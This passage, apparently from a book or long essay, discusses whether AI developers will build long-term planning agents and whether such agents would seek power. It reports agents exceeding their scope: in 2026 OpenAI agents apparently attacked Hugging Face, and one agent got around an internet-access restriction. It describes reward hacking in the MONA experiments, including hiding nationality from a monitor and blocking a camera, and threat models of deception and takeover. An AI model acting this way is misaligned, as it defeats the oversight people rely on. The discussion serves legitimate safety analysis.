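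The same caution applies to what agents do unprompted. METR reported in August 2026 that agents tested that July had pursued a multi-step course of action that nobody had assigned to them. The agents must have produced the intermediate steps themselves, and their behaviour was organised enough to make some planning likely. But the outcome doesn't show how far ahead any of them looked. An agent that took each opportunity as it arose could end up far from its assignment without having foreseen that it would. To tell the difference, investigators would need to find early steps that made sense only because of a later one, and evidence that the agent had predicted the connection. Even that wouldn't show whether the agent's aim outlasted the task.

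## Why developers build planning into their systems

A company that wants a system to plan can build in that ability rather than hope that training produces it by accident. It can write a search program, train a model on tasks that reward looking ahead, or surround a model with software that makes it propose, check and revise plans. A drug company, an army and a parcel service have different goals, but each may decide that a system that plans would serve its goals better.

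On this route, people do the instrumental reasoning. This makes the step from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit easier, since companies plainly pursue things that are useful to them. The step can still fail, because people also care about safety and the law, and a cheaper system that doesn't plan may do the job well enough.

### Tasks that leave little room for trial and error

Carlsmith's main reason for expecting AI systems to plan is that planning is useful. He argues that it is a powerful and general way to bring about a chosen outcome, especially in a complex and novel environment with few opportunities for trial and error.

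A parcel company can improve the text message it sends to customers by trying a hundred versions and keeping the one that works best, without knowing why it works. It can't choose the site of a £50 million depot this way, because it would have spent the money by the time it learned that the site was bad. It has to predict traffic, wages and demand at places where it has never operated, and compare the results. Carlsmith finds the same need to predict and compare options in selling new products, running scientific experiments and pursuing political or military aims, and in many of the smaller tasks these involve.

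The argument also covers systems that never act in the world directly. A system that only forecasts events might do better if it planned what data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

Carlsmith also lists reasons developers might not build planning into their systems. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning, at least at the levels of performance he knew in 2021, and perhaps most valuable tasks don't either. Specialised systems may need less planning than general ones. Developers might also avoid building systems that plan because such systems are dangerous or might deserve moral concern.

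Carlsmith's main reservation is about concluding that a machine will need some ability for a task because people often use that ability to do it. His impression is that such claims have a poor record. The self-driving cars he knew of had little broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected driving to require it. Similarly, someone who argued that storing food requires foresight would presumably overestimate the foresight of squirrels, which bury nuts for the winter.

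A machine may have learned a version of an ability without having an explicit program for it, so it can be hard to tell whether a claim that a task needs planning has failed. For example, a chess network that plays like a grandmaster without a search program may still be looking ahead internally, as Leela's does.

Carlsmith was about 80 per cent confident that developers would have strong incentives to build capable, strategically aware planners once they could. Kokotajlo thought this too low. He pointed out that some tasks that seem to need planning do need it, since self-driving cars have to find routes and tree search works very well in board games. He also suspected a selection effect, in which the tasks researchers attempt early tend to be the ones with shortcuts. A reader replied that people had treated chess as a central problem long before anyone had a feasible approach to it, so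 its shortcut is fair evidence against our intuitions about what tasks require.

Kokotajlo's other reply is that some tasks consist of planning. If a customer asks for a system that gathers data, learns a general model of the world, uses the model to plan how to achieve something and carries out the plan, any such system is a planner by definition. This is true, but few customers care about the method. A customer who wants parcels delivered would accept a system that delivered them without planning.

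### One planner for many tasks

A planner might end up doing a task that doesn't require planning. Carlsmith compares this to tables made of flammable wood. Buyers don't want their tables to burn, but if flammable wood is the cheapest material, manufacturers have an incentive to use it.

In his version of the argument, developers lack large amounts of training data for most useful tasks, so automating those tasks one by one is expensive. The best method may be to train a general system that can learn a new task from a few examples. Perhaps the best way to get such a system is to train planners with a broad picture of how the world works and then adjust them for each task.

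The economics depend on the number of tasks. Let *G* be the cost of the general system, *g* the cost of adapting it to one task, and *S* the cost of building a specialised system for one task. For *n* tasks, the general system is cheaper if:

G + ng < nS, or n > G / (S − g)

If a general system costs $500 million to build and $1 million to adapt to each task, while a specialised system costs $6 million per task, the general system pays for itself after 100 tasks. A company with only ten tasks would spend less by building specialised systems, unless it can rent a general one from another company.

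Kokotajlo makes a similar point about cost by comparing agents with vehicles. He imagines a sceptic in the age of steam applying Carlsmith's doubts to engines. Engines were then too heavy and weak to move themselves, and the sceptic could have taken this as a sign that stationary engines would always matter most. But a factory that makes vehicles, together with some roads, provides transport for almost every job. Likewise, he argues, a developer can spend a great deal on one agent and then copy it for almost any task, even if a specialised tool would do most of those tasks better.

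One reader accused Kokotajlo of hindsight. Cars and computers look inevitable now, but in 1950 people could reasonably have expected computing to stay in central buildings that sent out results. Kokotajlo accepted that this part of his argument wouldn't persuade anyone who doesn't already think people should have predicted the outcome. The comparison also doesn't show that the general system has to plan. In the cost argument, the formula implies that generality saves money, but the claim that training a planner is the best way to get generality is a conjecture about techniques.

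### Google Maps and the tool proposal

The oldest proposal for avoiding agents is to build AI that plans but doesn't act on its plans. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of an early AI safety organisation, Karnofsky (2012) argued that people should picture advanced AI as a tool like Google Maps. The program scores several routes for distance and likely traffic and displays the best. The driver can take it, ask for another or ignore it.

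Karnofsky describes a tool and an agent as two programs with the same first step:

| | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action would do most to raise some quantity, given the data | The same |
| Step 2 | Explain the calculation to the user | Carry out the action |

He thought almost all existing software could run as a tool, and that intelligence probably works in separable steps, listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any. If so, a programmer can leave out the instruction to take an action.

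In proposing tools, Karnofsky assumes that developers will build planning, because the first step already involves predicting results and choosing based on that prediction. He disputes only whether the program that makes the plan should also carry it out.

A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described how the second step changes in practice. He writes a program that answers a question. Once it does so reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible, because he wants to stop doing the job by hand. In Karnofsky's own plan for gathering data, the tool would likewise start by proposing what data to collect, and its users could drop particular stages of review once experience showed that those stages worked.

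*Tools want to become agents* gives a further reason. If people ask a tool for the most effective plan that uses their resources, those resources include the tool itself. If the parcel company asks how to cut delivery times, the program might suggest directing the vans itself. It could suggest this only if it represented itself and what it could do, which Google Maps presumably doesn't. A person in the company could also have the idea without the program's help.

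### Whether tools lose to agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents because agents are more profitable and more intelligent. The argument about profit rests on Amdahl's law, a rule in computing for how much a whole process gains when one part gets faster. As that part speeds up, the slower parts take up a larger share of the total time.

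Suppose a program takes 60 seconds to plan a van's route, and a dispatcher takes another 60 to check it.

| Speed of the program | Time per route with the dispatcher | Time per route without |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 10 times faster | 66 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 100 times faster | 60.6 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

With the dispatcher, the process can never become more than twice as fast as it was. Removing her at the start doubles the speed, but removing her after the program has improved multiplies it by about 100. So the company gains more speed by removing her as the program gets better, and at some point it may accept a somewhat worse route in exchange for that speed.

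People may also stop adding anything to a program's performance. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Branwen, games were increasingly decided by the people's mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

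Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, accepts this for quick decisions such as guiding missiles or trading shares, but not for strategy. He argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and that the people in charge will have the time and good reason to choose among them. A strategy that people approve in advance can include very fast responses to particular events.

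Amdahl's law can also support Drexler. If the company spends 25 weeks preparing its decision about the depot and the directors spend one week reviewing it, removing the review saves less than 4 per cent of the time. But if AI cuts the preparation to one week, the review takes half the total, and the directors are in the same position as the dispatcher. Drexler would have to answer that the depot is important enough to justify the extra week, which seems right for a single large investment but is less convincing for a thousand medium-sized decisions a year. Carlsmith also expects pressure towards full automation as slower humans hold back faster systems.

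Branwen's second, more ambitious argument is that agents should be more intelligent than tools. An agent can always refrain from acting and so do whatever a tool does, which means the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when action doesn't help. A system that can choose what to examine, how long to compute and which examples to learn from should also learn more from the same resources. Even a very limited choice can be valuable. If customers look at two queues picked at random and join the shorter, the longest waits are much shorter than if they joined one at random. Looking at a third queue adds much less benefit.

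Much of this evidence is about adaptation rather than planning. The essay counts attention mechanisms, by which a network gives more weight to some parts of its input, as a kind of action. A network can learn this weighting as a stored response, without predicting what will follow from looking at one word rather than another. In the queue example, the customer does compare options, but only two. If most of the benefit comes from a small amount of choice, developers have a strong reason to build in some planning and a weaker reason to build in a lot.

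### Services, and a chief executive in four parts

Drexler proposes comprehensive AI services as an alternative to a single powerful agent. Many systems would each perform a bounded task, and one of those tasks would be developing new services. Together they could do anything a general agent could. He therefore sees no compelling reason to build a self-modifying agent with its own goals, which would be harder to make and control.

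His approach still involves planning. He treats engineering design as a planning task and describes a system in which one component discusses the project with the customer, another turns the customer's wishes into a specification, and others generate, simulate and score designs. No component has the job of improving its own structure or steering the world as a whole.

Carlsmith uses a similar example, the long-term strategy of a company's chief executive. In his version, four systems share the work, and for the parcel company they might operate like this:

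1. A generator proposes three plans: start night deliveries, buy a rival, or cut the drivers' rest breaks.
2. A forecaster predicts that they will add £4 million, £6 million and £9 million to earnings.
3. A third system predicts whether a panel of human judges would find each plan legal and ethical, and rejects the cut in rest breaks.
4. A fourth breaks the purchase of the rival into tasks, such as valuing the business, arranging a loan and drafting an offer, and sends them to other systems.

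The forecaster isn't designed to raise earnings and would predict a loss as readily as a gain. The third system isn't designed to raise them either, and the fourth would divide up any plan it received. Together, though, the four systems satisfy both parts of Carlsmith's definition. They contain a model of what actions lead to, and they select an action because its predicted outcome scores well. If interest rates rose and the forecast for buying the rival fell to £2 million, the company would start night deliveries instead.

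The combined system therefore does plan, and Carlsmith adds that this should surprise nobody, because the engineers designed it to. Dividing a planner into parts changes how easily people can inspect and interrupt it. They can test the forecaster against last year's results, replace the third system if it misjudges the law, or put a board of directors between steps 3 and 4. The directors do part of the planning if they really compare the plans, but if they approve whatever they receive, then on Carlsmith's account it may make no difference that they are human.

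What developers reward in each part of a system also matters. Drexler distinguishes selecting advice for its actual results from selecting it for the results it would have *if the client followed it*. Suppose honest advice would earn the client £100,000 but has only a 50 per cent chance of acceptance, while slicker advice would earn £60,000 and has a 90 per cent chance. The slicker advice earns more on average, £54,000 against £50,000, so a system judged by actual results would choose it, whereas a system judged as if the client always accepts would choose the honest advice. Only the first standard gives the system a reason to plan around the client's psychology. Drexler admits that competition may favour that standard anyway, because persuasive systems sell well.

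Drexler also warns that AI services working together could behave like an agent even if nobody intended it, and he calls for more research on how to prevent this. That makes his position closer to Carlsmith's than his chapter titles suggest. Carlsmith observes that many of Drexler's arguments are aimed at self-improving or unbounded agents. A company could accept all of those arguments and still buy planning systems for every department.

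### How much goal-directedness buyers want

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions the first step of the standard case for catastrophe, which is that people will build goal-directed systems because goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable. She argues that "goal-directed" covers very different things. At one extreme, a utility maximiser would try to control everything that affects its goal. What she calls pseudo-agents pursue goals without the same interest in control, and she argues that the market may prefer weak pseudo-agents.

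The parcel company's needs fit this description fairly well. It wants a system that will find another route when a bridge closes, but not one that bribes the council to keep the bridge open, even if that would speed up deliveries. An employee who stopped at nothing to meet a target would be a liability, and a buyer might pay extra for a system that asks before doing anything unusual.

*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, a reply to Grace, argues that how agentic advanced systems are will depend on how they arise. If they arise through explosive self-modification, they will probably be utility maximisers. If they emerge from an economy in which many weaker systems help build their successors, buyers will care about trust and reliability, which may push towards less agency.

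Finding another route when a bridge closes is still planning, though. Grace's objection therefore has little bearing on whether systems will plan, but it does bear on how far ahead they will look, how much they will control along the way, and whether they will treat their owner's other wishes as constraints. These are the features that make planning dangerous, so it would be a mistake to infer that customers who want planners also want maximisers.

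### Predictors without goals

If developers could get most of the benefits of advanced AI from systems that don't plan, the argument from usefulness would be much weaker. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed such a system in 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their Scientist AI is meant to understand the world rather than act in it. Its two main parts are a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and a system that uses those theories to answer questions and gives a probability for each answer. Later that year Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

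Bengio and colleagues suggest using the Scientist AI to speed up scientific research and to act as a guardrail for other companies' agents. When an agent proposed an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if that probability were too high. The guardrail has to predict accurately, but it doesn't need goals of its own. However, it is useful only if other developers build agents, so in proposing it, Bengio and colleagues concede that they will.

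The usual objection is that a good predictor is most of a planner. A programmer could add the rest with a short loop:

1. List some possible actions.
2. Ask the predictor how likely each one is to achieve the goal.
3. Take the action with the highest probability.
4. Observe the result and start again.

If the predictor gave three routes a 60, 70 and 85 per cent chance of getting medicine to a hospital by nine, the loop would send the courier along the third route. In Karnofsky's terms, the loop turns the predictor from a tool into an agent, because it acts on the predictions instead of only reporting them.

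The loop is harder to write than it looks because its first step, listing candidate plans, requires a search. Listing good strategies for a company is harder than listing three roads, and the *IMWM* experiment showed that perfect predictions don't help a planner that never considers a plan that would work. However, language models, which developers already have, could propose the candidates. So a Scientist AI might show that a machine can have knowledge without planning, but not reduce the incentive to add planning afterwards. Whether anyone did so would depend on who had access to the predictor and what rules they followed.

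A Scientist AI might also need some planning for its own work. To recommend an experiment, it has to compare what different experiments would reveal. It could consider only the evidence each would provide, without planning what anyone should do with the answer. A developer might reasonably regard this as harmless, but it would still be planning in the sense of choosing an action for its predicted result.

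Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has instead put planning at the centre of his design. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes a system with two modes. In one, it reacts to what it perceives. In the other, an actor proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the outcome, a cost module scores it, and the actor adjusts the sequence to lower the cost. The system can then train its reactive mode to imitate the plans, much as MuZero used search to produce good stored responses.

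Meta, where LeCun then worked, tested part of this approach in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. To control a robot arm, the system took a picture of the desired result, predicted where different sequences of movements would lead, and chose the sequence whose predicted result was closest to the picture. The arm made the first movement, and then the system planned again. These were short tabletop tasks, so we can learn little from them about strategy. But LeCun rejects the view that language models will lead to human-level intelligence, and his programme arrives at planning from quite different premises. That is some evidence that developers choose planning for reasons beyond the popularity of one technology.

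### Agents on the market, and the pauses of 2026

In 2021 Carlsmith thought that the systems then in use mostly lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. He noted that this might partly reflect what developers could build, but might also suggest that there would be little economic demand for these abilities. The evidence now suggests the opposite. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book on AI risk, observes that laboratories are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it.

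In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said that by its own measurements it had reached the first target, which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that month that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. The agents are still supervised, roughly as the system administrator's program was before he let it run unattended, and OpenAI intends to automate more of the work.

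Large companies are also using agents more. In August 2026 McKinsey reported, in *The state of AI in 2026*, that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37 per cent. Companies may be investing before the benefits arrive, or copying one another, so the survey is better evidence of demand for agents than of their usefulness. A product sold as an agent may also do very little planning.

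Several pauses in 2026 tested whether developers can resist this demand. In July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and it moved to contain them. It then paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Hanna and Ameisen expect reinforcement learning to put more pressure on models to plan than other kinds of training. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. But OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after the large run restarted.

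The September pause was broader. After an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it would stop all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

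Giving up a planned release is expensive, so these decisions show that companies can resist the pressure to sell agents. As with Thorstad's remark about robbing banks, a company can want the money that planners would earn and still decline to earn it in a particular way. But OpenAI stopped to add safeguards, and said it would resume when it was confident in them. It didn't propose to replace its agents with systems that can't plan. Its competitors didn't wait, and two days after the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which Business Today described as built for longer work tasks. By the time Hong compared six models on real work, OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for him to include.

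## Whether long-term planning about the world converges too

An agent that plans a week of programming may be indifferent to what happens afterward. The argument that AI systems will seek power is about systems that look months or years ahead, understand people and institutions, and keep the same aims from one job to the next. Even if AI systems converge on planning for everyday tasks, this broader kind of planning could still be rare.

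### Horizon, scope and persistence

| Kind of planning | Planning horizon | What the world model covers | How long the goal lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess program choosing a move | The end of the game at most | The board | One game |
| An agent repairing a company's software | Hours or days | The code, the tests and whatever else the task touches | One assignment |
| An agent with open-ended aims in the world | Years | People, money, computers and the agent itself | Until it succeeds or someone stops it |

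The three properties can vary separately. A program that schedules repairs to a town's bridges over the next thirty years has a long horizon, but its model contains only bridges, budgets and rust, so it can't plan to stop the council from replacing it. A language model that answers legal questions may know a lot about councils but have no goals for anything after its answer ends.

How far ahead a system plans (its horizon) also differs from how long it keeps a goal (its persistence). A system that draws up pension plans considers results forty years ahead, but stops pursuing each client's interests when the next client arrives. A delivery system might keep the goal of delivering parcels for as long as it runs, but plan each trip separately and never beyond that evening.

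Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning doesn't require long-term planning about the world. It includes both "episodic" planning and planning that is "ongoing" and "open-ended". A system can meet the definition even if it plans only when someone gives it a task and has no objectives the rest of the time, or if it plans just to choose a single action.

Seeking power makes sense to an agent only if it has enough of all three properties. If its model leaves out people and computers, it can't represent power over them. If its horizon is too short, the power would arrive too late to help. If its goal ends with the task, it has nothing to use the power for afterwards.

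### How far each route goes

An agent that improves itself will tend to widen its world model, because anything that affects its goal is worth knowing about. It will also look further ahead if its goal extends beyond its present plans. But an agent that cares only about today's deliveries has no reason to turn itself into one that cares about next year's, and Bostrom's argument about goal-content integrity implies that it has a reason not to. Self-improvement can therefore make an open-ended planner more capable, but it doesn't explain where the open-ended goal came from.

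Training can easily give language models a wide scope, since they learn from text about almost everything. It can also lengthen their planning horizon if the reward comes at the end of a long task, because it then strengthens actions whose benefits come late. Carlsmith thinks reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps is likely to produce long-term objectives by default.

Training supports persistence less directly. If every episode starts from scratch, nothing the system does in one episode can raise its reward in the next. A persistent goal could still appear by accident. Carlsmith describes a system that trains on mazes whose exits all have a green arrow beside them, and learns to look for arrows instead of exits. Similarly, a system that trains in one-day episodes might learn to keep the shelves full without learning that this stops mattering at midnight.

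Developers want planners with long horizons and broad world models, because their customers need long and varied jobs done. They have less need for the system itself to keep the same aim over time. A company that wants a factory to run well for ten years can keep that aim in a written brief, give the system a new assignment each week, and change the brief when its plans change.

### Soares on long tasks and wanting

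The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued in 2023 that this separation will be hard to maintain. He thought that being able to finish long, unfamiliar tasks is more or less the same thing as having wants. His examples of such tasks were large engineering projects and a series of novels that foreshadows its ending in the first volume. Language models at the time were bad at such tasks and also didn't seem to want much, and he thought each fact explained the other.

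His reason is that the world is large, partly hidden and full of surprises, so a plan made at the start will fail. A system that reaches distant targets therefore probably aims at them again after every setback. By "wanting" he means only this persistence, and he makes no claim about feelings. He also doesn't claim that the system will want what its developers trained it to produce.

One reader objected that a chess program plans very well but will do nothing if its opponent tips over the board. Either the program wants to win, in which case wanting in this sense is a poor guide to how a system behaves in the world, or it doesn't, in which case long plans are possible without wants. Soares had already granted that chess is a partial exception. He wrote that a program that reaches checkmate however its opponent moves does behave as if it had a goal, and that this differs from wider wanting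 in degree. This seems right, but the chess program's persistence covers only the board, and pursuing checkmate won't give it a model of the room.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a more serious objection. If a system is good at answering "Which action would do most to increase X?", someone can ask it the same question about Y. The system may be skilled at working out which actions lead to which outcomes without having a lasting attachment to either X or Y.

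In an earlier comment, Soares explains why he thinks a reasoner has to stay involved throughout. A biologist who planned a whole research programme in advance would need a branch for every possible sequence of results. With twelve experiments and four possible results each, that makes 4¹², or almost 17 million branches. Christiano asked why the user couldn't ask the system again after each experiment. That would take twelve answers, and the system would not need to want anything in between.

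Part of this disagreement is about what counts as the system. If software keeps prompting a model for the next step towards X and carries out each answer, the combination returns to pursuing X after every setback, so it wants X in Soares's sense. But the model itself may drop X as soon as the prompt changes. Christiano pointed out that arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what a system wants, and a user who can change what it wants by typing a new prompt has a good deal of control. He therefore thought it was an equivocation to move from "the whole system wanted to finish the task" to "the AI will undermine its safety tests".

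A defender of Soares replied that a person can describe how to destroy the world without wanting to, but answers in order to serve some other goal. By analogy, a system that answered hard and varied questions well enough would probably have goals too, and answering questions might not be the main one. This comparison isn't very strong, because people have lives outside the questions they answer, and the dispute is about whether such a system would have anything similar.

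Another reader observed that people take up and drop many aims without trying to preserve them, as when a pie shop opens because pies are profitable and closes when they aren't. The reply was that such aims serve lasting ones, such as money and status. An AI system's assignments could come and go in the same way, so it matters a great deal whether they serve a lasting aim.

Better performance on long tasks has not settled the matter. One critic gave 70 per cent odds that by December 2025 AI would write novels that readers preferred to a random bookshop novel at least half the time, and expected such systems to remain tools. A reader replied that nobody had said how to measure whether a system is still a tool. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person a week, which is consistent with both views. Soares's argument gives good reason to expect a system to persist within a task,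 but much less reason to expect it to keep pursuing the aim after the task ends.

### Power as the robustness of plans

Preparing for setbacks can look a lot like gathering power. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) imagine two people travelling to an airport by bus. One of them has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. The money is valuable here only because it lets her change her plan, which gives her more power than the other traveller.

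Levinstein and Rushing call this goal-robust power, which an agent has if it can achieve its goal under many different circumstances. They distinguish it from resource-control power, the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to humanity, including other people's labour. They also describe goal-agnostic power, which an agent has if an observer who doesn't know its goal would still expect it to succeed.

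Robustness matters more as goals become more distant. Somebody who wants a sandwich and has the ingredients doesn't need a backup plan. But if a journey has ten stages, each of which works 90 per cent of the time, the traveller will complete it about 35 per cent of the time. An equally reliable backup at every stage would raise that to about 90 per cent. On a journey with a single stage, the same backup would raise the chance of success only from 90 to 99 per cent.

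According to Levinstein and Rushing, an agent seeking this kind of power must be able to distinguish how the world is from how it wants the world to be, judge how difficult a plan is, work backwards from its goal to the conditions that must hold first, and break those conditions into smaller ones. The traveller might notice, for example, that a bus and a taxi both depend on the traffic while a train doesn't. A good general planner has these abilities, so if planning about the world converges, the search for robustness should too.

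Such an agent would not necessarily try to control humanity's resources. Levinstein and Rushing describe an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi and will always need computer chips. It could seize the chip factories, but it might do better to help preserve an economy that makes chips, improves their design and survives disasters. Similarly, most people would accept an easy $10 million, but many would avoid becoming president of the United States because the job would get in the way of what they care about.

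A takeover might also be the most robust plan in some circumstances, such as when people threaten to switch the system off or compete with it for a scarce material. Levinstein and Rushing therefore remain agnostic without more information about the system's goal. They personally estimate a 25 per cent chance that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

### Agents that tests may not expose

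*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) asks governments to prepare for AI systems that nobody can test safely. Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term planning agents in general, not only those trained with reinforcement learning, have an incentive to deceive people and resist human control. They expect tests of sufficiently capable agents to miss this tendency.

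Horizon and persistence explain why. An agent whose goal ends with the test gains nothing by passing so that it can do something else later, but one whose goal extends beyond the test may have a strong reason to behave well until it is over. The second agent's good behaviour in the test is poor evidence about what it will do later, and the better it plans, the weaker that evidence is.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. *Position* (2025) instead proposes basing regulation on the sequences of actions that an agent takes autonomously. These are easier to observe than an agent's reasons, but they are an imperfect guide to how far ahead it plans. The driver who follows signs to an airport acts for six hours but rarely plans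 beyond the next junction, and signing a contract is a single action that may be part of a plan for the next decade.

The case for such rules doesn't depend on long-term planning being the usual outcome. If only a few developers built these agents and tests could not identify them, the danger would remain.

### Short-term objectives

An agent can plan an afternoon's work well and care about nothing after it. Carlsmith thinks such short-term, or "myopic", objectives might help with safety. An agent with a longer horizon has more time to gain power and use it. It also has more reason to accept a disadvantage at first for a later gain, for example by appearing well behaved in order to get released. An agent with a short-term objective has weaker incentives to do these things, and may be more willing to give up power once it no longer needs it.

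The safe time horizon for a system gets shorter as the system becomes able to do more in a given time. A very capable system could do a lot of harm in an afternoon. Carlsmith also mentions that a system could tamper with its own clock.

He sees two larger problems with relying on short horizons. The first is that competition will push companies to automate long-term jobs more fully, even though short-sighted systems could do parts of those jobs and even write the long-term plan. The second is that developers who choose systems by their performance don't directly control the systems' goals. But he adds that short-sightedness is a fairly simple property, which may make it easier to produce and check than most.

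### Training for long plans without long-range incentives

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to get useful long-term behaviour from training that looks only at the present. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call their method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA strengthen actions according to different sums:

Ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards

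MONA: reward now + an overseer's approval now

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. She must give it without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose a parcel company trains an agent to choose each day's work. The reward is high when parcels arrive on time and customers rarely complain.

| Today's action | Reward today | Reward tomorrow | Manager's approval |
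|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver as usual | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Move stock to a nearer depot | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| Reload the vans in an odd order that proves faster | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Disconnect the complaints line | 0 | 30 | 0 |

Ordinary training adds up both days' rewards and favours disconnecting the complaints line. Training on today's reward alone favours delivering as usual. MONA favours moving the stock, which is a sensible investment. The manager only has to see no merit in disconnecting the line, and doesn't need to recognise it as a trick.

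Disconnecting the line is an example of reward hacking, or earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. MONA is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all of them.

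They tested the method in three small settings. The first two used agents based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, with two steps in each episode.

In the first setting, an agent wrote tests for software and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on their correctness but not their coverage. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that all had the same answer, so that trivial code would pass. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents earned less reward but wrote code that did much better on separate, high-quality tests.

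In the second setting, an agent rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to accept it. The applicant's nationality affected how the simulated loan performed, and a monitor checked the rewritten text for any reference to nationality. Ordinary training taught the agent to hide the nationality in a code and use it in the decision. The third setting ran for more steps on a grid with blocks and a camera, and ordinary training taught the agent to obstruct the camera and score twice. MONA agents learned none of these tricks.

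Better foresight by the overseer produced better behaviour, though even fairly noisy foresight could work well. Multi-step hacking could return when the approval depended on actual outcomes.

The drawback is that an agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. In the table, the odd loading order is worth 5 more than moving the stock, but the manager sees no point in it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA on existing systems because the risks from those systems were limited. That was a year and a half before OpenAI's agents apparently attacked Hugging Face.

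MONA also can't prevent a single bad action that earns a high reward, such as flattering a user, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer who approves its actions. An agent may also get aims from elsewhere, such as from a "character" that developers have instilled in it. But the experiments show that a system can learn steps that help later without being rewarded for the later results, because the overseer looks ahead instead. Training for long tasks therefore need not create an agent that cares about the distant future, although a company that wants the best possible performance may choose training that does.

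### From some power to catastrophic power

Thorstad objects that even if long-term planners become common and often find power useful, we can't infer from this how much power they will pursue. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, therefore needs a separate argument. Hardly any people try to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because they would fail, but also because most find the prospect unappealing.

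The usual argument for the stronger claim is that AI systems will have the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that a system can be misaligned without being dangerous, for example if it slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. To cause a catastrophe, an agent must either care far too little about human disempowerment, which he calls catastrophic underweighting, or value something else so much that achievable amounts of it outweigh disempowerment, which he calls rapid swamping.

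How far ahead an agent plans affects whether it would gain from taking over the world. Suppose an agent values each delivered parcel at 1 and human disempowerment at minus 1 billion, and a takeover would let it deliver 10 million more parcels a year. The takeover would be worthwhile only if the agent counted parcels more than 100 years ahead. If it valued disempowerment at only minus 1 million, the gains would outweigh the loss after about five weeks. A short horizon therefore protects better against a moderate error in an agent's values than against a large one.

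Thorstad doubts that errors will be so large. He notes that many examples of bad goals come from very simple systems, such as one that was supposed to open chests with keys but started collecting the keys. Modern language models understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

This answer shows that GPT-4o can recognise a monstrous plan, which the simple systems could not. It is weaker evidence about what an agent would do, because a model can describe good reasons without acting on them. Carlsmith expects capable systems to understand their designers' intentions, and sees the problem as getting them to pursue those intentions for their own sake.

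Thorstad also denies that Turner's theorem that optimal policies tend to keep options open and avoid being switched off can support the catastrophic claim. He imagines replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent can only count sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that optimal policies will tend to go there. Either agents would do so, which would give designers an easy way to neutralise dangerous ones, or a sensible agent would see that these states are all much alike, in which case counting states is not a good guide to what agents will do.

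Turner's theorem also compares an agent's actual values with shuffled versions of them, and Thorstad questions what we can learn from that comparison. He would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two acts would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. It also may not follow that a system developers have trained with reasonable care could easily have had shuffled values.

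### When the value of power predicts behaviour

Tarsney defends part of the claim that Thorstad attacks. He considers an agent facing a series of choices and chance events that ends in some outcome. He defines the agent's power at any point as the range of probabilities it can give to the possible outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its values favour no outcome in advance.

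The agent is more likely to choose one position over another if it can do everything there that it could do in the other, and more. If the position expands what the agent can do in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will accept some risk to reach it. Tarsney thinks this gives some support to the usual claims about survival, information and money.

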